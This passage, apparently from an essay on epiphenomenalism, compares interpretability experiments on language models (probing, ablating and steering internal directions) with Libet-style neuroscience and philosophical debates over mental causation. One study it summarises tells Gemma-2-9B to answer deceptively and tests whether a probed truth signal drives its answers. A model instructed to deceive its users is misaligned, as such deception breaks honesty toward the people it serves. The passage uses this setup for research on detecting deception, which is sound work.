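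A signal that predicts correctness may simply reflect how hard a problem is. It could affect how cautiously a model words its answer without changing which answer it picks, and the flip rate would not measure this.

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) told Google's language model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to answer deceptively when judging factual statements true or false. A single direction in layer 20 separated true statements from false ones with an AUROC of 0.98. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen true statement gets a higher reading than a randomly chosen false one, so 0.5 is chance. Ablating the direction changed 18.1 per cent of the answers, so the direction as a whole is not epiphenomenal with respect to the answer.

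Tiwari and colleagues then split the direction into parts using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few features out of 16,384, each with its own direction. They ranked the features by how well they aligned with the probe, and separately by how strongly small changes in each feature affected the model's preference for "True" over "False". Only 22 features were in the top 200 of both lists.

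Removing features that were high on both lists changed between 13 and 27 per cent of answers, depending on how many they removed. Features that were high only on the probe's list changed 6 per cent, and random features 1 per cent. A further experiment compared sets of 16 features:

| Features removed | Answers changed | Relative shift in the probe's reading |
|---|---|---|
| chosen for alignment with the probe and for how active they were | 17.6% | 0.40 |
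| high on both lists | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| best aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| random | 0.8% | 0.00 |

The features best aligned with the probe changed its reading three times as much as the shared features did, but changed half as many answers. The contrast was weaker when Tiwari and colleagues used a stricter test, ranking features on one half of the statements and removing them on the other. In that test, removing shared features changed 12.2 per cent of answers, and removing probe-only features changed 8.5 per cent. In all these tests, probe-only features changed several times as many answers as random ones, so they are weak causes of the answer rather than epiphenomenal.

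The share of answers that changed rose to 31 per cent as the number of shared features removed grew to 96, but fell to 10 per cent when all 126 were removed. The lowest-ranked features had been shifting the answer in the opposite direction, so removing them cancelled part of the effect. An experimenter who tested only the removal of all 126 would have underestimated the influence of most of them.

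A flip rate can also reveal effects that the plain invariance test misses. Removing 16 shared features changed the answers to 90 of 800 statements, 86 from "True" to "False" and 4 from "False" to "True". The share of "True" answers fell from 88.75 to 78.5 per cent. If 45 answers had changed each way, the share would have stayed the same despite the 90 changes.

### Pushing a signal

Walsh and Barkett (2026), in *Representation Without Control*, tested whether a language model uses a distinction that matters to human gamblers. People tend to take more risks after a loss on paper than after one they have settled, a pattern economists call the realization effect. Walsh and Barkett wrote 756 pairs of prompts that differed in whether a past outcome was still open or already closed, and recorded the activations of Gemma 3 4B in layer 18. They took the difference between the average activations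 for open and closed prompts as a direction. The closed prompt had the higher reading along this direction in 91 per cent of new pairs, and in 81 per cent of pairs that asked for a risky choice.

Walsh and Barkett then steered the model along this direction while it chose a wager between 1 and 1,000 Swiss francs. The average wager rose by 7 to 15 francs at each of four positive steering strengths, but it also rose by 12 francs when they steered in the opposite direction. The median change was zero every time. They conclude that a representation can be readable without controlling the model's choices.

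A control experiment makes this conclusion less certain. Walsh and Barkett asked the model directly whether each outcome was realized or only on paper. Steering toward "realized" raised the share of "realized" answers from 14.0 to 19.8 per cent, and steering the other way lowered it to 12.0 per cent. Accuracy stayed close to chance throughout. So either the model barely uses this direction even to answer a question about realization, or the edit missed the variable it does use. Walsh and Barkett treat the control as diagnostic only, partly because some prompts contained the instruction twice.

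In *Lagged Coupling*, Xun (2026) followed a similar gap through training. Xun tested six sizes of Pythia, a family of models with public copies from many stages of training. The sizes ranged from 160 million to 12 billion parameters, and each was tested at eight stages. Probes could already read the target variable at the first stage tested, after 1,000 training steps, with an AUROC of at least 0.990 at every size. The models' own answers improved much later. In the largest model, the AUROC of the output's preference for the right answer rose from 0.524 to 0.909 over training.

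In 43 of the 48 combinations of model size and training stage, steering along the probe's direction had no detectable effect compared with steering along random directions of the same length. In four of the other five, all within the first 2,000 steps, it pushed the model away from the right answer. It helped only in the largest model at step 8,000, and that effect was gone by step 16,000. Chance alone would produce about two detectable effects in 48 tests.

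Xun found that the representations were readable early, but steering had no reliable effect even at the last stage. The experiment therefore did not show the direction becoming causal later, although Xun claims in the paper's subtitle that representations become readable "before they become causal". A second experiment on two sizes of another model family, OLMo-2, gave similar results, but Xun rates it as weak evidence under a rule fixed in advance.

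In the two largest models, the measurement noise was 0.029 and 0.033 on the scale of the answer score, while the largest effect anywhere in the study was 0.016. An influence of that size in these models would have gone unnoticed.

*Represented but Ignored* (Peng and Nuchged, 2026) tested whether four models that take speech as input use tone of voice. In matched recordings, speakers said the same or nearly the same words as a question or a statement, or with different emotions. In seven of eleven combinations of model and task, the tone was readable inside the model but influenced the answer less than a written description of it did. In an extreme case, one model's activations separated questions from statements perfectly, yet the model called every recording a statement.

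But when Peng and Nuchged steered the activations along the difference between the two class averages, the model's preference shifted in the predicted direction in all 18 cases they tested. In one model, a push of twice the average distance between angry and neutral recordings raised the share of angry recordings recognised as angry from 36.6 to 100 per cent. Strong pushes also made models misclassify recordings from the other class, so steering biased the answers towards one class without improving the models' ability to tell the two apart.

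Peng and Nuchged repeated the test with activations that occur naturally. They saved the activations from one recording at the position where the model gives its answer, then inserted them while the model processed a matched recording with the opposite tone. On one set of emotional recordings, all 16 average shifts went in the expected direction. Peng and Nuchged say that the steering results strongly disfavour a "purely epiphenomenal interpretation". By the definition used here, they are right to reject it, because a representation that influences the answer too little is still a cause of it.

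However, the inserted activations contained everything the model represented at that position, not just the tone of voice, so the test resembles silencing a whole brain area with muscimol. Matching the words and the speaker makes other differences less likely but cannot exclude them. Peng and Nuchged had also chosen the layer where the tone could best be read out with the model's own output mapping. An edit there should affect the answer more easily than an edit in a layer chosen because a separately trained probe works well.

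### What counts as setting a feature

Both sides of such a dispute can question whether an edit set the feature. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald, 2025) shows how this can make a causal model impossible to refute. In the paper's example, Sofia believes that A causes B, and asks Omar to set B to 5. Her model predicts that A will keep its usual distribution. Omar does something that makes B equal to 5, but A is now always 1. Sofia replies that he must have set A as well and asks him to try again. Once he finds an action that leaves A's distribution unchanged, she takes the result as proof that she was right.

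Her test could not have failed, because she accepted an action as an intervention on B only if it had the effects her model predicted. Under this rule, every model that fits the undisturbed data also passes every experiment. For language models, someone who thinks a feature is epiphenomenal could dismiss any edit that changes the answer by claiming it must have changed something else too, and someone who thinks the model uses the feature could dismiss any edit that has no effect.

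The rule is hard to avoid. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that four plausible requirements lead to it whenever an action changes the data at all:

- If an action has exactly the results that the model predicts for an intervention, it counts as that intervention.
- No action counts as two interventions with different predicted results.
- Whether an action counts as an intervention does not depend on which other interventions the modeller considers.
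- An action that creates dependencies forbidden by the graph does not count as an intervention.

We therefore have to drop at least one requirement. For example, we can accept only interventions that cut a variable off from its causes, or treat every action as an intervention on a single variable. Experiments can then refute a model, but they may also refute sensible models if many different actions are possible.

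Another option is to count only the simplest action that gives the variable its new value. This needs a standard of simplicity from outside the model. Jørgensen and colleagues imagine a person who can walk to any of three fields on the left, two of which have a reward. Picking one of these fields at random brings a reward two times in three, but taking the shortest path always leads to the field without one. Whether "go left" brings a reward therefore depends on which action we consider simpler.

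Setting total cholesterol also has no single effect, because it does not specify which of the two kinds of cholesterol, LDL or HDL, to change. In a simplified model, one more unit of LDL raises a heart-disease score by 2, and one more unit of HDL lowers it by 1. Both changes raise total cholesterol by one unit, so a model that contains only the total predicts the same rise of 0.5 for each.

A probe's reading can be a mixture of the same sort. In Tiwari and colleagues' experiment, features that moved the reading a little changed many answers, while others moved it more and changed fewer. The effect of "changing the truth signal" therefore depends on which features produce the change. Researchers can avoid the circular rule by specifying the edit before they see the answers, including its layer, direction, size and the conditions for counting it as valid. Xun did this, but specifying the edit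 in advance does not guarantee that the chosen direction is the variable the model uses.

### What follows from an edit without effect

Ablation tests only one value of R, zero, so it can miss a cause that has a backup route. Steering tests more values, but usually only a few, and at one layer. Walsh and Barkett edited only the current last token. Later layers could still read the outcome's status from earlier tokens, so the original information may have reached the answer that way.

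The probe may also have found the wrong variable. Tiwari and colleagues tried another type of probe at four settings of a parameter that limits its weights. Its training accuracy stayed at or above 98 per cent, but its 30 most important features changed. The lists from the two extreme settings shared only 7 per cent of the features that appeared on either. Many directions can therefore predict a property almost equally well, and ablating one may leave the others intact. Usama and Chang acknowledge that they would also miss a nonlinear signal.

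An edit along the right direction can still change other variables. Suppose the network also uses a second direction v, and v·w = 0.3. Raising R by 10 then raises the reading along v by 3. An edit along w alone is therefore not guaranteed to be a surgical intervention, because the directions that the network uses need not be at right angles to one another.

Edits can also create activations that never occur in normal use. In Xun's largest model, the typical size of the activations along the probe's direction grew from 0.038 to 2.16 during training. An edit of length 1 was therefore about 26 times the typical size at the first stage and less than half of it at the last. This may help explain why some early edits made answers worse, although Xun also tried other strengths and reports no clear effect in the combinations where steering had failed. Walsh and Barkett found that many steered answers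 were not in the required format of two numbers.

A changed answer under such an extreme edit shows that the activations can influence the output, but not that the model relies on them in ordinary use. Tiwari and colleagues checked that every answer remained "True" or "False" and that the probabilities of other tokens changed little. Such checks make it less likely that a flipped answer results from general disruption, but they cannot show that an edit with no effect reached the right variable.

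### Removing a feature from the network and from a model of it

Ablation removes a feature from the network, whereas the omission argument removes a variable from a causal model of the network. The results can differ. For example, jamming the faithful relay changed what the machine did, but a forecaster could still ignore the relay. So an ablation doesn't show whether a forecaster needs the feature, regardless of whether it changes the network's answers.

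None of the five studies compares the forecasts of a causal model of the answer with and without the feature. Walsh and Barkett come closest. In their data, a reading one standard deviation higher went with a wager 84.44 francs higher. After they controlled for properties of the prompt, including its subject, the size of the outcome and whether it was open or closed, the difference fell to 5.21 francs and was no longer significant. The reading added little to a forecast of the wager from these properties, but it could still be a cause, as the relay was.

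Comparing forecasts of A with and without the reading R is uninformative when the forecast already uses a complete recording of a layer's activations h. R is calculated from h, so P(A | h, R) = P(A | h) whether or not the network uses R. The comparison is informative only for a smaller model with a limited set of features, tested on new texts and on edits to the remaining features. Researchers with access to every variable can run that test, but they still have to choose which variables the smaller model should contain.

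The forecast must also be of the model's behaviour rather than of the correct answer. Early in training, Xun's probes predicted the correct answer almost perfectly, while the largest model's own output was barely better than chance. Leaving out a reading that is highly informative about the correct answer may therefore barely reduce the accuracy of a forecast of what the model will do.

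## The felt intention to move

Researchers can overwrite a language model's activations, but they have no comparable way to edit what a person feels. Huxley held that the feeling of willing an act is only a sign of the act's cause, and a century later, experiments on the timing of intentions seemed to support him. Here R is the felt intention, the conscious experience of wanting to move now, and A is the movement. If Huxley was right, R represents a movement that is already under way, but R does not help cause it.

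### Libet's clock

*Time of Conscious Intention to Act* (Libet, Gleason and colleagues, 1983) compared the moment people feel they want to move with the start of the brain activity that precedes the movement. Five students supplied nearly all the data. Each watched a spot of light that circled a dial every 2.56 seconds. After one full revolution, the student could flex the fingers or wrist of the right hand at any time. In most sessions, the experimenters asked them to let the urge appear on its own, without planning.

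After each movement, the students reported where the spot had been when they first became aware of wanting to move. In some sessions they named a position on the dial. In others they said whether the awareness had come before or after the spot reached a position shown to them afterwards. Both methods gave similar times.

Electrodes on the forearm recorded the moment the muscle became active, and this moment counts as time zero. Electrodes on the scalp recorded the readiness potential, a slow negative shift in voltage that precedes voluntary movements. The shift is too small to measure for a single movement, so Libet and colleagues averaged the recordings from 40 movements at a time.

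| Event | Average time before muscle activity |
|---|---|
| Readiness potential starts, some movements planned (12 series) | 1,025 ms |
| Readiness potential starts, all movements spontaneous (20 series) | 535 ms |
| Readiness potential starts, all movements spontaneous, late type (5 series) | 270 ms |
| Reported awareness of wanting to move | 204 ms |
| Reported awareness of moving | 86 ms |

The readiness potential started before the average reported intention in all 37 series. In the 20 series in the second row, the gap averaged 343 milliseconds.

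To estimate errors in using the clock, Libet and colleagues also had the students time a faint pulse to the hand. The reported times were 47 milliseconds too early on average. Subtracting this error moves the felt intention to about 150 milliseconds before the muscle activity and widens the gap. But a pulse to the skin may be easier to time than an urge. Andersen (2009), in *The Causal Structure of Conscious Agency*, cites critics who found other biases in the method. Correcting for these would shrink or even remove the gap.

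Libet and colleagues concluded that the brain can begin to initiate a spontaneous act before the person is aware of any intention. They did not conclude that the intention has no effect. The intention still came early enough for a person to veto the movement, and the students remembered urges they had suppressed.

In three series, students also said some movements had surprised them because they had felt no intention beforehand. Like Huxley's frogs, these cases leave open whether the intention contributes to the movement when it is present.

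### Two graphs with the same order of events

Haggard and Libet describe the reasoning behind the experiment. If the intention came before the readiness potential, it could have started the neural preparation. If it came afterwards, it must be a consequence of brain activity, "rather than the cause of it".

The timing does rule out one arrow. If the reported times are roughly right, an intention felt 204 milliseconds before the movement cannot have started activity that began 535 milliseconds before it. But the movement comes after both. With P for the early brain activity, at least two graphs fit this order:

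- chain: P → R → A
- fork: R ← P → A

In the chain, the felt intention works like the relay between the sensor and the machine, while in the fork it is a side effect, like the lamp.

Suppose that P occurs on half of all occasions and that the intention, R, matches it 90 per cent of the time. The movement follows with probability 0.8 if its direct cause is present and 0.1 if it is absent. In the chain, the direct cause is R, so producing the intention by intervention makes the probability of movement 0.8, and preventing it makes the probability 0.1. In the fork, the direct cause is P, so the probability is 0.45 whether the intention is produced or prevented. The three events can occur at the same times in both models.

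Recordings without intervention could in principle distinguish these two graphs. In the chain, R screens off P from A, while in the fork, P screens off R from A. This test works only if P and R are measured on every occasion, including those without a movement, and there are no hidden common causes. Libet and colleagues could not run it because they had no usable measurement of P for single movements, and every recording they averaged ended in a movement, so the probability of A in their data was always 1.

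In *Consciousness, Causation, and Confusion*, Mathieson finds the same mistake in later work. For example, the psychologists Roediger, Goode and Zaromb wrote in 2008 that a conscious intention cannot cause an action if an earlier neural event correlates with the action. Mathieson points out that causes have causes of their own. By the psychologists' reasoning, the relay could not drive the machine, because the sensor always comes on first.

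Predicting a movement earlier or more accurately does not show that the felt intention plays no part in causing it. *Psychological Epiphenomenalism* (Mathieson 2024) describes experiments in which brain scans predicted which of two buttons people would press up to ten seconds before they consciously decided, with 60 per cent accuracy compared with about 50 per cent for guessing. In another experiment, electrodes inside the brain predicted a decision to press a key 700 milliseconds ahead with 80 per cent accuracy. In the conveyor belt example, the parcel also predicts what the machine will do, even though the sensor is a cause.

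### The readiness potential as accumulated noise

The early activity may not be a decision. Libet and colleagues considered the possibility that neural activity wanders at random until it reaches a threshold, and that the brain decides to move only then. The decision might then coincide with the felt intention. They replied that something must bias the random activity from the moment the averaged readiness potential begins, so the brain would still initiate the act unconsciously.

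In 2012, Schurger, Sitt and Dehaene showed in *An accumulator model for spontaneous neural activity prior to self-initiated movement* that no such starting event is necessary. In their model, a weak constant input and random noise add up while the total gradually leaks away, and a movement follows when the total crosses a threshold. Researchers who align their recordings to the movement select moments when the noise happened to be high. Because the noise changes gradually, it was usually somewhat high shortly before the movement too, so the average shows a slow rise.

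In a simplified example, the activity fluctuates around zero with a bell-shaped distribution, and the correlation between its values at two moments halves for every 300 milliseconds between them. For all the moments when the activity is exactly at the threshold, it was on average at half the threshold 300 milliseconds earlier, a quarter 600 milliseconds earlier and an eighth 900 milliseconds earlier. The averaged curve looks like preparation for a movement, although nothing started at any of those times.

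Schurger and colleagues tested the model by interrupting people with a click at unpredictable times and asking them to respond as fast as possible. A slow negative shift tended to precede the fastest responses, as one would expect if the activity had already drifted close to the threshold. These shifts could not have been preparation for the click, since nobody knew when it would come.

Other results make it doubtful that the readiness potential marks an unconscious decision. Researchers found that the potential tended to begin later before movements with early awareness than before those with late awareness, the opposite of what one would expect if it caused the awareness. A related signal, from the side of the brain that controls the moving hand, did begin earlier when awareness was earlier. In 2019, Maoz, Yaffe and colleagues reported in *Neural precursors of decisions that matter* that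 the readiness potential appeared before arbitrary choices between charities but was absent when the choice determined a real donation.

If the noise account is right, the time between the start of the readiness potential and the felt intention is not evidence that an action was already under way. But the account doesn't show that the intention has an effect, because crossing the threshold could be the common cause in a fork, producing the feeling and the movement separately.

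More precise recordings do not settle which of these graphs is correct. *Neuronal responses in the human primary motor cortex* describes a paralysed patient who acted through a brain–machine interface. The patient's felt intention largely coincided with activity in the motor cortex, whereas felt intention tends to follow activity in premotor and parietal areas. The paper calls its findings correlational and proposes stimulation experiments to test for causes.

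### Changing the report and changing the intention

*Free Will and Neuroscience* describes an experiment, published in 2007, in which Lau, Rogers and Passingham intervened by applying magnetic pulses to the pre-supplementary motor area, a region involved in preparing movements, while people performed Libet's task. A pulse 200 milliseconds after the movement made people report an earlier time for their intention to move. Banks and Isham changed the reported time without stimulating the brain. They played a tone between 5 and 60 milliseconds after people pressed a button, to suggest that the press had happened later than it did, and people reported a later time for their intention too.

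Lau and colleagues manipulated brain activity after the movement, and Banks and Isham manipulated the timing of a sound. The intention and the movement had already occurred, so these manipulations could change only the memory or report of the intention. This is like overwriting the machine's record of its own action, which leaves the action unchanged, whatever caused it. The experiments therefore do not test whether the intention affects the movement.

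They do show that the report is partly a reconstruction, which weakens the timing evidence that the case against conscious intentions relied on. If events after a movement influence the reported time, the average of 204 milliseconds may not be when the feeling occurred.

Zschorlich and Köhling (2013), in *How Thoughts Give Rise to Action*, changed people's intentions before the movement. They asked people to form a strong intention to move the wrist in a certain direction, then applied a weak magnetic pulse to the motor cortex. The intention determined the direction and force of the movement. Without an intention, the pulse produced only weak muscle activity with no clear direction.

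Zschorlich and Köhling directly manipulated only the instruction they gave. People who followed it felt an intention, but their brains also prepared the movement, and this preparation could explain the result even if the feeling were a side effect. The pulse also triggered the movement, so the experiment shows how intending affects the motor system's response, but not whether a felt intention makes someone start to move.

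### If-then plans

Psychologists have more evidence about intentions that people form well before they act. An implementation intention specifies when, where and how to pursue a goal, in the form "when situation x arises, I will do y". Mathieson describes a study of women who strongly intended to examine their breasts for lumps within the next month. All of those who had also planned when and where to do it did so, compared with 53 per cent of those who had not. In a study of students, 29 per cent of one group exercised vigorously for 20 minutes in the following week, compared with 39 per cent of a group that learned how exercise protects the heart and 91 per cent of a group that also made a plan.

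Gollwitzer and Sheeran's 2006 meta-analysis of 94 tests found that planning had a medium to large average effect on whether people reached their goals. *The when and how of planning*, a 2024 meta-analysis by Sheeran, Listrom and Gollwitzer, covered 642 tests and found average effects of 0.27 to 0.66 standard deviations, depending on the kind of outcome. If the outcomes have a bell-shaped distribution, about 61 to 75 per cent of people with a plan do better than the average person without one.

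Here the experimenters controlled whether people were asked to make a plan. If the groups were otherwise alike, the difference in behaviour shows that planning has an effect. But the people in the comparison group had no such plan, conscious or unconscious. Isolating the effect of consciousness would require comparing people who were conscious of their plan with people who had the same plan unconsciously. In the study of breast examinations, the 47-point difference could be due to the plan, consciousness of it, or both.

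The plans also differ from the urges in Libet's experiment. People form the plans hours or days before acting, and the planned situation then triggers the behaviour largely automatically. A conscious plan could therefore affect behaviour even if the urge felt just before the movement did not.

### Psychological epiphenomenalism

Some psychologists think the experimental evidence as a whole shows that consciousness has no effect on behaviour, a view Mathieson calls psychological epiphenomenalism. Oakley and Halligan proposed a model of this kind in 2017, in which unconscious systems do all the reasoning, deciding and planning. These systems also produce a running personal narrative, which consciousness passively observes.

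Besides timing experiments, Oakley and Halligan rely on evidence that people can do complex things unconsciously. For example, some people with damage to the visual cortex report seeing nothing but can still avoid obstacles, a condition known as blindsight. Mathieson replies that an unconscious process may be able to produce a behaviour without producing it every time. It may be only a back-up, so behaviour without consciousness doesn't show that consciousness has no effect when it is present. People with blindsight also move more slowly and less reliably than people with normal vision, so the unconscious process doesn't fully replace conscious sight.

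Mathieson also takes up the philosopher Stockdale's argument that Libet's method assumes what epiphenomenalists deny, because people can report when they became aware of an intention only if the awareness affects the report. This is a problem for someone who claims that awareness has no effects at all. But the invariance test concerns one action at a time, and a felt intention could affect what people later say about the clock without affecting the wrist movement. Even the report could match the awareness only because both have the same unconscious cause, though Mathieson rightly asks for evidence of this.

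Much of the dispute comes from undefined terms. Mathieson complains that researchers on both sides often leave "causation" undefined and use "consciousness" in different senses. A state is phenomenally conscious if it feels like something to be in it. It is access conscious if it is available for reasoning, speech and controlling action. It is higher-order conscious if the person is aware of being in it through introspection. We may learn little about one kind of consciousness from an experiment on another.

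"A conscious intention caused the action" is ambiguous too. It can mean that the intention caused the action and the person happened to be conscious of it, or that being conscious of the intention made a difference. Mathieson criticises a well-known review by Baumeister, Masicampo and Vohs for using the studies of if-then plans to support a claim about consciousness, even though none of the experiments varied consciousness separately.

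Mathieson's own earlier defence of consciousness relies on the same studies, but adds an argument. He imagines a man who resolves to offer food to a homeless person outside a shop the next Saturday, and does so. He argues that the man would have been less likely to act on the intention at that moment if it had been unconscious. He knows of no experiment in which unconscious plans worked as well as conscious ones, and says that epiphenomenalists must explain in some other way why conscious plans work.

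The argument concerns access consciousness, which Mathieson defines as an enhancement of a state's functional role that, among other things, makes the state more likely to have its usual effects. An access-conscious intention is therefore more likely to lead to action by definition, and no experiment could show otherwise. The experiments can show that such states occur. Whether the feeling of intending makes a difference remains open, and Mathieson leaves that question to further research.

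Mathieson recommends a difference-making account of causation, on which a cause changes the probability of its effect. The invariance test is similar, but it also requires that the change come from an intervention. He acknowledges that such an intervention may be hard to arrange, because manipulating consciousness is likely to change other variables that influence behaviour.

### Andersen's test pairs

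Andersen applies the interventionist approach to conscious action. She objects that Libet's experiment treats the will as a brief, separate event that makes neurons fire. If the conscious intention itself consists of neural activity, then finding that other neural activity came first is no evidence about whether the intention has effects.

Andersen replaces the felt urge with three variables: whether a person has a conscious goal, whether they consciously perceive the relevant information, and whether they carry out the action with conscious attention. Each variable has two values, so there are eight possible combinations. Andersen looks for what she calls test pairs, two combinations that differ in only one variable and lead to different actions. One test pair is enough to show that the variable is a cause, but showing that it isn't requires checking every possible pair. The joint invariance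 test has the same asymmetry.

This is a good reason not to infer from examples of automatic behaviour that consciousness has no effect. An experienced driver may steer without thinking about it, but we learn what conscious attention contributes only by comparing automatic driving with attentive driving.

Andersen finds a test pair for each variable:

- People who can see a cup reach for it in the right direction and with the right hand shape, while blindfolded people do not.
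- People whose self-esteem is under threat tend to judge others by stereotypes without noticing. Those who learn about this, and want to avoid it, can reduce the effect on their behaviour.
- In a driving simulator, people who concentrate on driving notice more traffic signs and respond faster than people absorbed in a telephone conversation.

But each comparison changes more than consciousness. A blindfold removes visual information as well as awareness of it. People who learn about their stereotypes receive new information, and a telephone conversation gives the driver a second task. An epiphenomenalist could attribute the differences in behaviour to the information or the extra task. Andersen's table would need further variables for information and tasks, held fixed while consciousness changes.

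Blindsight comes closer to isolating awareness, because some visual information still guides action without conscious sight. Andersen notes that people with blindsight do not perform nearly as well as sighted people. But the brain damage that causes blindsight also reduces how much information reaches the rest of the brain, so the comparison does not isolate awareness.

### An experiment that would meet the invariance test

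To apply the invariance test to the felt intention, an experimenter would have to produce or prevent the feeling before the movement and leave every other influence on the movement unchanged. Suppose people perform Libet's task while a computer monitors the brain activity that prepares the movement. Whenever this activity reaches a certain level, the computer picks at random whether to produce an urge to move, suppress any urge, or do nothing. The action A is a movement within the next half second.

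The felt intention passes the test if the share of movements is the same in all three conditions. The condition without intervention is the control. To cover other values of R, the experimenter would also have to vary the strength and content of the urge, for example by producing an urge to move the other hand. For the joint test, the experimenter would have to repeat the comparison at several fixed levels of the preparatory activity.

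A small influence would be easy to miss. If people moved on 50 per cent of undisturbed trials and suppressing the urge lowered this to 45 per cent, the experimenter would need nearly 1,600 trials in each condition for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the 5 per cent significance level.

The experimenter also has to check that the urge appeared or disappeared as intended. The usual evidence is the person's report, which later events can alter. Some of Libet's students also said they watched for the urge when they knew they would have to time it, so it would be better to ask about the urge only on some trials, chosen at random and announced afterwards. The standard for a successful manipulation must not depend on whether the person moved, or the test would become circular.

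None of the experiments described here meets these conditions. A magnetic pulse that produced an urge might also excite the neurons that move the hand, and a change in the number of movements would then be weak evidence about what the feeling does. A more precise tool could reduce this problem, but the conditions may be impossible to meet if the brain activity that has to stay constant also determines the felt intention.

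## Conscious states fixed by brain states

Many philosophers think a felt intention cannot be changed, even in principle, while the person's brain state stays the same. They hold that mental states supervene on brain states, which means that mental states cannot differ unless brain states do. Two people in exactly the same brain state would then have exactly the same experience. The same experience can still occur with different brain states, just as different sets of coins can add up to a pound. The brain states that can make up a given mental state are called its realisers.

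Suppose that a brain has four equally likely states, and let A be the withdrawal of a hand from something hot:

| Brain state x | Pain R | Probability of withdrawal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 0.9 |
| 2 | yes | 0.9 |
| 3 | no | 0.1 |
| 4 | no | 0.1 |

Pain is a function of the brain state, R = b(x), and the undisturbed probability of withdrawal is 0.5.

### A test that nothing can fail

To find out what pain contributes on its own, an experimenter would have to remove the pain while keeping the brain in state 1. Muscimol is too imprecise for this, but even a perfectly precise drug would fail if state 1 realises pain, because pain is then present whenever the brain is in state 1.

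So if an intervention on R has to leave x alone, no intervention on R is possible. "No intervention on R changes the probability of A" is then vacuously true, because there are no such interventions. It would be true even if pain caused every withdrawal. Every mental state that supervenes on a brain state would count as epiphenomenal with respect to every action. By the same reasoning, the temperature of a gas would be epiphenomenal with respect to the bursting of its container, because the temperature cannot change unless the molecules move differently.

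The formula for the invariance test leads to the same verdict. Suppose a modeller draws an arrow from x to R and treats b as R's mechanism. Setting R then deletes b and leaves x alone, so P(A | do(R = r)) is 0.5 for both pain and no pain, and R passes the test, as the lamp did. But the tie between state 1 and pain cannot be cut the way the lamp's wire can. The figure of 0.5 is an average over combinations that include state 1 without pain, which cannot occur. Removing the arrow does not help, because nothing in the model would then explain the correlation between x and R, and the model would be incomplete.

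The simplest repair is to add a clause to the definition. R is epiphenomenal with respect to A if

- it is possible to set R to each of its values by an intervention, and
- P(A | do(R = r)) = P(A) for every value r.

Under this definition pain no longer counts as epiphenomenal, but only because the test does not apply to it, so the result does not show whether pain is a cause. For the test to apply, we have to either allow interventions on R that also change x or deny that x fixes R completely, and philosophers have tried both.

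### Kim's exclusion argument and the wrong experiment

The modern debate began with an argument by the philosopher Jaegwon Kim:

1. Mental states supervene on physical states but are not identical to them.
2. Every physical event that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause. Philosophers call this the causal closure of the physical.
3. Physical events do not regularly have two separate sufficient causes.
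4. So mental states do not cause physical events.

If the brain state already accounts for the withdrawal, the pain plays no further part in causing it. Kim wrote in 2005 that "there is only one causal process here", which runs from one physical state to the next. He made an exception for mental states that can be defined by their function, such as a state defined by the inputs that produce it and the behaviour it produces. Each instance of such a state can be identified with the physical state that realises it, which makes premise 1 false. But he did not think this would work for the felt quality of experiences, such as the painfulness of pain.

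Shapiro and Sober replied in *Epiphenomenalism: The Dos and Don'ts* (2007) that the argument depends on the wrong experiment. That experiment would keep the brain state and remove the pain, which is impossible and, in their view, irrelevant. An experimenter should hold fixed the common causes of pain and withdrawal, such as the heat of a stove, which may cause both pain and a spinal reflex. The experimenter should not hold fixed the brain state that realises the pain, so that state may change when the pain is changed. Moving the brain from state 1 to state 3 in the example removes the pain and lowers the probability of withdrawal from 0.9 to 0.1. Shapiro and Sober would count this as evidence that pain causes withdrawal. They insist that which mental states have effects is a scientific question that armchair argument cannot answer.

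### Baumgartner's argument from Woodward's definitions

Shapiro and Sober relied on the theory of causation in Woodward's *Making Things Happen* (2003), which defines causes by what interventions on them would change. In *Interventionism and Epiphenomenalism*, Baumgartner (2010) argued that this theory, which rests on two definitions, rules out what they wanted to defend.

X is a *direct cause* of Y with respect to a set of variables V if and only if some possible intervention on X changes Y, or the probability distribution of Y, when all other variables in V are held fixed at some value. A contributing cause acts through a chain of direct causes and must pass a similar test, with the variables outside the chain held fixed.

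I is an *intervention variable* for X with respect to Y if and only if

- I causes X,
- at certain values of I, X depends only on I and no longer on its other causes,
- every directed path from I to Y goes through X, and
- I is statistically independent of every cause of Y that lies on a path that does not go through X.

The second definition, unlike the first, is not relative to a set of variables V, so an intervention on pain has to be independent of the brain state even if the modeller leaves the brain state out of V.

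Applied to pain, Baumgartner's argument runs as follows:

1. If pain causes withdrawal, an intervention variable for pain with respect to withdrawal is possible.
2. The brain state causes withdrawal.
3. Supervenience is not causation, so the path from the brain state to withdrawal does not go through pain.
4. The intervention variable would therefore have to be independent of the brain state.
5. Anything that changes the pain also changes the brain state.
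6. So no such variable is possible, and pain does not cause withdrawal.

Unlike Kim's argument, this one does not need a premise about events with two sufficient causes, so its opponents cannot answer it by accepting that withdrawals have both a mental and a physical cause. Baumgartner does not believe the conclusion. He thinks only scientific investigation can show whether mental states have physical effects, and he takes the argument as a reason to doubt either Woodward's definitions or the claim that mental states are distinct from their realisers.

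The argument uses no experimental results. It counts pain as inert because nobody can run the experiment. This is the empty verdict again, derived from a definition of "cause" instead of a definition of "epiphenomenal".

Woodward suggested in 2008 that causal claims "lack a clear sense" if the interventions they refer to are impossible on conceptual or metaphysical grounds. Baumgartner points out that Woodward's 2003 definitions make such claims false instead. He therefore formulates a weaker theory that applies only where interventions are possible. This restricts "cause" in the same way that the added clause restricts "epiphenomenal". The weaker theory blocks the exclusion argument, but it cannot support the claim that pain makes people withdraw their hands.

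### Letting the brain state change

Woodward (2011), in *Interventionism and Causal Exclusion*, argued that exclusion arguments rest on mistaken assumptions about what one should hold fixed. He revised the definition of an intervention to make an exception for supervenience. Baumgartner (2013), in *Rendering Interventionism and Non-Reductive Physicalism Compatible*, sets out the result. The first two conditions on an intervention variable I stay the same, and the other two become:

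- every directed path from I to Y goes through X, or through a variable related to X by supervenience or definition, and
- I is statistically independent of every cause of Y that lies on neither kind of path.

When testing whether X is a direct cause of Y, one holds the other variables in V fixed, except those related to X or Y by supervenience or definition.

The experimenter may now change the brain state along with the pain. In the example, producing pain raises the probability of withdrawal from its undisturbed value of 0.5 to 0.9, and removing pain lowers it to 0.1, whichever realiser the experimenter uses. Pain therefore fails the invariance test and is not epiphenomenal.

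The answer is clear only because both realisers of pain have the same effect. If the probability of withdrawal were 0.95 in state 1 and 0.85 in state 2, "producing pain" would have no single effect, for the same reason that raising total cholesterol has none. The experimenter would have to say which realiser to use, or how often to use each.

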